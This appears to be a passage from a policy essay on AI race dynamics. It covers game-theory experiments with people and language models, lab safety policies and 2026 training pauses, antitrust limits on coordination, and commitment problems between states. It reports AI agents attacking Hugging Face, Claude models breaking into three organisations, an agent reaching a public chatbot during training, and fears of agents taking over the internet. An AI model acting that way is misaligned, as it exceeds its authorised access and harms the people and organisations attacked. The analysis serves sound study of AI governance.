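The largest difference between the experiment and an AI takeoff is that the risk was private. A participant who won recklessly could lose only their own money, and the loser was safe. With a 90% maximum, staying half a step behind an unsafe rival is a good strategy because the rival carries all the risk. A lab that came second to a rival with an uncontrollable AI would not be protected in this way. The experiment therefore can't show whether fear of a shared disaster would lead rivals to slow down together, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

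It also gave participants nearly ideal conditions for reciprocity. They faced the same rival throughout, saw every move immediately and could respond in the next round. The chance of another round was also the same for everyone, so the results don't show how much a shorter race or a delay in detecting moves would reduce restraint.

### Language models in the same race

Labs already use language models for much of their work, and governments may come to rely on them for strategic advice. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote both studies, so this one is not an independent check on the first.

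They also built a statistical model for each kind of player to predict the next move from five facts: the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column shows the share of predictive weight on the rival's last move.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
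| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. This matters more for sustaining restraint than the average does, because a rival gains nothing by holding back if the other player's next move doesn't depend on it. GPT-5-nano usually played Safe whatever happened, so a rival willing to play Unsafe could have exploited it. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of responding to the rival, although it played Safe much more often than people did.

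Pham and colleagues point out that the 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model played Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low, and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy doing the same thing, so the opponent's last move predicted the model's next one even if neither was reacting to the other. Any study that pairs a model with itself could mistake similarity for reciprocity.

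Some models responded to the size of the risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe play fell from 100% when the maximum risk was 10% to 54% when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano's rate stayed between 12% and 15% in all three conditions.

Each model's play also varied much less than the human participants' did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play, without defining the groups in advance, and found eleven patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. If many organisations relied on the same model, their conduct in a race could become more uniform.

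Instructions changed the models' behaviour more than the choice of model did. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues used instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A lab or government that knew which model its rival was consulting would therefore know little about the model's advice unless it also knew the instructions.

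### More players, and whether the models understood

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. The newer one, GPT-5.4-nano, played Unsafe in 84% of its moves with three players, 87% with four and 84% with five. GPT-5-nano did so in 16%, 27% and 22%. Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play, although several of the theoretical models predict that it would. This is weak evidence against those models, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

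When given no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, playing Unsafe in 33% of its moves when last and 20% when leading. With descriptions that encouraged risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading. The researchers suspect this reversal occurred because players who take more risks are more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played much the same way in every position.

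It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested only one in detail, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time.

The same model's play changed with details that should have made no difference. The researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same rules. When P stood for Safe, changing the story shifted the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points, but the story had no effect when Q stood for Safe. The model's unsafe moves therefore shouldn't be treated as considered judgements about risk. Stronger models may well understand the race better, but the study doesn't test this.

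### Do models notice when the future is short?

The race experiments kept the chance of another round constant, but Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied it in a series of tournaments modelled on Axelrod's. They used the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told the models the probability that a match would end after each round. The models played against one another and against ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and permanent retaliation. Over five phases, strategies that scored well in one phase became more common in the next.

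| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well, since it cooperated in most rounds above the 0.5 threshold for permanent retaliation and almost never below it. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation made the least sense. It died out there by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16.

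A government advised by a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash might therefore keep an agreement until it looked likely to end, then abandon it abruptly. Advice from a model like GPT-4o-mini would leave a government open to exploitation at that point. But both models are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once. The cooperation rates also depend partly on which opponents survived into the later phases.

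Payne and Alloui-Cros call the differences between companies' models "strategic fingerprints". They also use nearly 32,000 written explanations to argue that the models' reasoning about the time horizon and their opponents helped determine their moves. The explanations do suggest that the models used this information, but a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its choice.

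A company's models also don't seem to keep the same pattern of play for long. OpenAI's models were the trusting ones in most of the 2025 tournaments. In the 2026 races, one of its small models was among the most cautious, and a later one played Unsafe in more than four out of five moves when it had several rivals. The two games have different payoffs, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a rival would still be unwise to predict a new model's behavior from its predecessor's.

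In another tournament, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another, a simple learning program and a player that chose at random. When the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. This is the most encouraging result for reciprocity between AI advisers, although it comes from a game that nobody could win outright.

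### Role-playing an AI race

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, comes closer to the decisions governments and companies would face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, they decide how to spend their research effort and choose up to two other actions, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. Each team commits to its choices before learning the others' and can keep its own secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often with dice.

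Most games had 8 to 12 players, and five larger ones took place at conferences. The hosts included think tanks, university courses, student groups, four AI companies and two insurance companies. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

In the simulations, companies nearly always raced when all research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Players usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and in quite a few games the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Being ahead did not protect the leader from retaliation, contrary to what the single-round view assumes. Several teams often reached the most advanced level in the same final turn.

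Teams found it difficult to reach agreements and to keep them. Deception was common, and a team might sign a treaty against dangerous research while secretly continuing it. Rivals who negotiated under time pressure near the end usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. If they did sign a hasty agreement, one side often broke it in the final minutes.

This resembles the problem of a known last round, because players can see that the session is nearly over. The wish for a dramatic finish may also contribute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed to rigorous verification. Even then, the ending typically depended on a dice roll that decided whether the AI was safe.

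These patterns are useful as warnings, but they are weak evidence of how likely each one is in reality. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the frequency of races depends partly on the rules. The same is true of secret breaches, which the rules allow. The findings also rely on the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper. They had filed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns as "common" or "usual" without counting them.

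The players weren't typical decision-makers either. Many were already worried about AI risk, and all five conference games were held at effective altruism meetings, where that concern is widespread. None of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. Portrayals of the Chinese leadership are presumably even less reliable.

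### From players to officials

The evidence from people and some of the language models supports a modest version of the argument that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. Players often respond to what a rival has done, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also responded to whether another round was likely. But responding to a rival can spread unsafe conduct as easily as restraint. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants could have settled into mutual safety but chose Unsafe more than half the time.

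It is hard to say whether officials would do better. They would have far more at stake than £2, and usually more time than the two minutes each participant had to choose a move, which might make them more careful. But they would act for large organisations, answer to voters or investors, and have to guess at rivals' moves, which participants could read on a screen. An official who wanted to reciprocate might be unable to persuade a cabinet to do so in time.

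Some fairly inexpensive experiments could close part of this gap. Researchers could run the same race with a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, or show each player the rival's moves two rounds late. They could also have teams with government experience play it, with and without advice from a language model. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

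## How have AI companies answered one another's restraint?

The evidence on whether AI companies reciprocate comes from their safety policies and their actions. The policies contain clauses about what a company may do if rivals are less careful, and in 2026 several companies paused training, delayed models or promised more openness. A company is reciprocating if it slows down because a rival did, but not if it slows down because its own AI agents broke into someone else's computers. Even then, it shows its rivals that it is willing to stop.

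### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a policy listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to have in place before going further.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival.

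The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts from the idea that some safeguards do society little good unless every company with equally capable models adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts these safeguards may therefore depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The October 2024 version included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a less careful rival was about to reach the same capabilities. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

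OpenAI's clause comes closest to a trigger strategy, because it lets OpenAI withdraw some restraint in response to a rival's conduct. It is a weak deterrent, though, because OpenAI says only that it may respond, and a rival that cut its safeguards would lose little more than part of the advantage it gained. The clause's conditions protect the public, but they would also slow OpenAI's response in a takeoff lasting a few months.

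Google DeepMind's clause suits a stag hunt, a game in which each player holds back if it expects the others to. The clause protects the company from being exploited by rivals that don't hold back, but if every lab adopted it, each could wait for the others to hold back first.

Anthropic's new condition only releases it from its promise. Whether the condition applies depends on how strong Anthropic's rivals are, and their caution matters only if it leaves them further behind. The same logic applies in Armstrong and colleagues' one-round race, where a leader can use its surplus lead to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms slow down together once they are level, which is the point at which Anthropic's promise lapses.

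All three clauses allow a company to do less if its rivals do less or catch up. TIME reported that Anthropic's February policy also commits the company to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. That gives a rival more reason to go first than the OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses do. But matching a rival's safety efforts doesn't necessarily mean matching its pace, so a lab that slowed down couldn't count on Anthropic to slow down too.

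### What prompted each move in 2026

Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos in January that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, but neither made an offer that a competitor could accept. The table lists the main moves that followed.

| Date | Move | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 lab employees ask for tools to slow AI down | Fear of automated AI research |
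| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic pauses some training and outside cyber tests | Probably its own models' break-ins |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Faster progress and OpenAI's incident |
| 12 September | OpenAI promises the same | Anthropic's promise |
| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Its own incidents |
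| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers' concerns |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes training data and proposes a common limit | Expected acceleration in 2027 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

Only one of these moves, OpenAI's promise of 12 September, was clearly a response to a rival's restraint. It concerned access for evaluators, which doesn't in itself slow anyone down.

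In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

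John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge could be valuable if the race is a stag hunt. But the signatories gave up little by signing, and they disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Labs therefore learned that many people at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down, but not whether those companies would use it.

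After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

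The two pauses came close together, but they are not clear evidence of reciprocity, because each company had its own problem to fix. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Pham and colleagues' experiment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It paired each model with a copy of itself, so matching choices need not have been responses to each other.

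Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), responded to a rival's accident rather than its restraint. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

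He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Current models are far more useful to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
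3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step is a sensible place to start because a company can take it alone without giving up much of its lead, and it makes the later steps easier to verify. Anthropic committed only to this step. It hadn't offered to slow down by any particular amount, so its rivals had no slowdown to match.

The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their endorsements differed a good deal. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators and didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Hassabis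 also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown, though Meta had delayed its own Muse agent to improve security.

Later in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one where an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

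OpenAI has since said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One would expect this where the second condition fails, because a lab that can't see how careful its rivals are can't reward them for it. OpenAI's pause was public, but no rival announced a slowdown in return.

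### Did the companies keep their promises?

Anthropic admitted a METR team in October but limits what the team can see. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully provided employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

OpenAI fell further short. None of the four assessments it arranged in November covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task Amodei proposed for evaluators. The assessors also can't read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

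Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the terms as a retreat from that pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. The three have an obvious grievance, but Balesni's account fits the published terms. OpenAI might still do better, since it plans a second, broader assessment with one evaluator, Transluce, in early 2027.

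If Anthropic were playing tit for tat, it would now restrict METR's access. That would hurt Anthropic's own safety work and reputation without harming OpenAI, so threats of retaliation can't explain why labs give evaluators access.

Amodei's own explanation relies on third parties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top, but acknowledges that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

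OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic fits this account, but its narrower programme suggests that a company may gain more reputation from announcing a safety practice than from carrying it out. Recruits can easily find out whether a company has outside evaluators, but few will study the terms of access.

### An offer of a common limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour much better. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI published its own scores to start the discussion, even though this lets competitors see where it stands.

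According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in training as early as 2027.

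A numerical limit could serve as a focal point, but a limit on perplexity has serious weaknesses. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit at GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

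Scores also depend on how each lab divides text into tokens and which texts it tests on, so labs can't compare them directly. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, and outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't define the milestone or name anyone to verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out.

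Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Publishing its own scores would be an easy and clear way for Anthropic to reciprocate.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

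WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, it gave up half its lead. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic loses about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a three-month delay the year before.

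This was the clearest case of a lab slowing down without an accident of its own to explain it. Its value as a signal to rivals is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They might have risen for other reasons, but if investors reward caution, a delay is less of a sacrifice than it seems. Labs would then be more likely to delay, but their delays would reveal less about whether they would slow down when investors objected.

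OpenAI replied within hours, though it may already have been preparing its response. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and for proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as saying they want shared standards because more careful companies would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI pointed to its September pause as an example of the difficult choices it makes alone.

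Both companies had therefore slowed down at some point that autumn, and both had asked for common rules, but neither had made its slowdown conditional on the other's. Amodei now wanted Congress to act, and suggested measures including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

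### When does slowing down become collusion?

An agreement would make it easier for rival companies to settle on restraint, but American competition law may forbid one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts use one of two tests to decide whether an agreement does so, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

- **Per se illegality** covers conduct such as fixing prices or agreeing to restrict output. Courts condemn it without asking about its effects or motives.
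- **The rule of reason** covers restraints that form part of a legitimate collaboration. Courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

A court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety argument would probably fail as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a defence from a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

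Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a collective promise to slow capabilities very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that continue to set their own timetables. However, the joint investment lacks the commitment that would slow the race.

Labs have more legal room to match each other's restraint when they do so without an agreement. Companies don't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by watching each other and adjusting, so a lab can lawfully hold back because it expects its rival to do the same. Labs can therefore reach the cooperative equilibrium of a repeated game, but they may not be able to discuss how to get there. Altman's claim that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption is correct for steps a company can take alone, such as giving outside evaluators access.

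Even public statements carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with analysts to tell its only competitor how they could end a price war. An executive who announces that his company will slow down if a named rival does might seem to be making the same kind of invitation. This may be one reason AI executives prefer to call for legislation.

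There are several possible safe harbours, none of them complete.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages against those that notify the authorities. It generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' separate research, as a pacing pact would have to.

**Government supervision.** In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix commissions because a federal agency had authority over the practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. CNN traced the idea to a July proposal by Hassabis for something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). That authority works under a federal regulator, and a purely private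 body without one would have weaker protection from antitrust law.

Companies may lawfully lobby together for legislation that would slow them all down, and once it passes they don't need an agreement among themselves.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already arranged the options in a similar order. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. They describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement, a single auditor that tests several companies' models, or a legal requirement. The first, which is voluntary, would be the quickest to start but the easiest to break. Legislation solves the antitrust problem, but it could arrive too late in a fast takeoff.

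### More than two players

Even a lawful agreement becomes harder to keep as the number of labs grows. Suppose n labs share a market equally while they hold back. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one round, after which they all race and nobody makes a profit. If the market is worth 1 per round, holding back is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and a breach is worth 1. Restraint therefore requires

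δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Now suppose outsiders take a share s of the market while the members hold back. Each member's share falls to (1 − s)/n, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/n. The table converts both conditions into response times for the earlier example of a takeoff with a 1-in-12 chance of ending each month.

| Members | Discount factor needed, no outsiders | Longest response time, no outsiders | Longest response time, outsiders take 30% |
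|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 8.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.2 months | 0.8 months |

The pattern doesn't depend on the extreme assumption that one breach captures everything. Each additional member reduces what the others get from holding back but doesn't change the reward for a breach.

A larger group also requires more trust in each member. In the LessWrong essay's stag hunt, the risk of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. A player with one rival should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that the rival will too. With four rivals, any of whom could start the race, it needs the same confidence that all four will hold back. If their choices are independent, that means about 81% confidence in each.

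The most important outsiders may be the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. If the members of an agreement stop at some level of capability and an open model later reaches it, their customers can switch to that model. The members can't punish thousands of separate users, and once people have copied a model, its developer can't recall it.

Developers outside an agreement do less to undermine its purpose if they are well behind the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower takes some of the profits without adding to the danger. That assumption understates the danger from less capable AI systems. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about small systems that users can customise until few safeguards remain. But an agreement among the leaders could still reduce the danger from the most powerful systems until the outsiders caught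 up.

If the outsiders continue at full speed, the agreement delays the frontier by exactly the length of the members' original lead, whether the members stop completely or continue at half speed. If the members stop, the outsiders catch up after as many months as they were behind. If the members continue at half speed, catching up takes twice as long, but the members use half of that time to make progress they would have made anyway.

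Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Without Chinese participation, an American agreement would therefore delay the frontier by at most about a year, the lower end of the year or two he hopes for. The delay could be longer if export controls slowed Chinese labs, or if those labs depended on copying the latest American models.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

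Critics of Amodei's plan suspect it would help the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls it regulatory capture. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large lab with one family of models can absorb more easily than companies that build many small custom models.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would burden new companies and could weaken open models, possibly the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The article also questions METR's independence, saying that METR has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting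 the industry police itself, particularly under the guidance of a man whose company is winning.

Amodei agrees with part of this. He has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Lawfare notes that he has also repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. Such an exemption would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it wouldn't help a new company trying to reach the frontier.

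Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. A limit on absolute capability binds the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, as happens in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The effect of the 60-to-90-day wait is less clear, because if it applied to every frontier lab, it would slow the followers too and could preserve the existing order. A costly audit is hardest on the labs with the least money. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they object to the design of a particular rule than when they treat all pacing as a cartel.

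If slowing down raises the leading companies' profits, as the cartel charge claims, they have more to lose by breaking an agreement, so repeated dealings can sustain it more easily. But companies that held back for profit would slow down where that was profitable, which might not be where the danger was greatest.

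## Can governments hold each other to restraint while power is shifting?

A government has to worry about what its rival will be able to do later as well as what the rival is doing now. If a takeoff is about to make one state much stronger, that state may sincerely promise to share the gains and still have no reason to keep its word once it can refuse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon used it to explain how two states can fight even if each knows how strong the other is and both would prefer a deal. The declining side acts early because its position will only get worse. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several explanations of war that had seemed separate.

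### From a half to nine tenths

Suppose two states divide gains from AI worth 100 a year, and each values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year. All present and future gains are then worth 1,000. The states are equally strong, so each takes 50 a year, worth 500 in total. Either could start a conflict with an even chance of winning everything. But fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, so a conflict is worth 400 to each, and neither starts one.

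Now suppose that one state, the leader, will have much better AI next year and can then insist on nine tenths of the gains. The laggard expects 50 this year and 10 a year afterwards, worth 140 in total. Even if the leader gave up its whole share this year, the laggard's total would rise only to 190, less than half of what it can expect from fighting now. A permanent share of 45 a year would satisfy the laggard and leave the leader better off than a conflict would. But next year the leader will be able to take 90, and nothing will make it settle for 55.

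Reciprocity fails here even with perfect, immediate inspection, because the leader is getting stronger without breaching anything. The laggard wants to deter a decision that the leader will make a year from now, when the laggard's threats will be much weaker. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this shift in power raises P, the leader's payoff when cooperation breaks down. With payoffs of 5 for a breach and 3 for mutual restraint, raising P from 1 to 2.5 raises the minimum discount factor at which the leader will keep cooperating from 0.5 to 0.8. If P reaches 3, the leader loses nothing by ending cooperation, however patient it is.

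Faster responses help much less with this problem than with ordinary breaches. In the example, the leader can keep the laggard's consent through concessions if the laggard's chance of winning a conflict falls by no more than about eight percentage points a year. A fall from a half to a tenth would have to take at least about five years. Renegotiating every month instead of every year barely changes that figure, because the leader can concede only about a twelfth as much each time.

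The problem gets worse the more the states care about future years. If they gave each year half the weight of the one before, the leader could buy off the laggard with this year's gains alone.

The laggard would also accept the shift if a conflict destroyed more than 62% of the value, as a nuclear war surely would. The more realistic danger is therefore something much less destructive than war, such as an attack on the leader's data centres.

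### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The leader could try to keep the laggard strong enough to enforce the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, which brings some immediate benefit and has a fixed chance of producing transformative AI. Research may also cause an accident that hurts both states. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period, and the other loses.

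Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Having only one state experiment also reduces accidents.

Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far apart they are. In one of the draft's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it thinks it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it keeps its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a laggard would race from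 any distance. A large gap is enough to prevent a race if those advances are worth less, but no gap can prevent one if they are worth much more.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1 in the same example, the deal failed at every gap, because a leader with less to fear from a race had less reason to share technology. Some of their deals hold even when one side can't observe the other, because a laggard that gets free technology may not find secret research worth the expense, especially if transformative AI is far off.

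Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 that the treaty should stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but several countries that could soon have built them objected. The superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is uncertain how much the bargain contributed to this restraint. Stafford and Trager cite one scholar who denies that the United States committed itself to providing assistance, and studies that suggest civilian help makes weapons programmes more likely.

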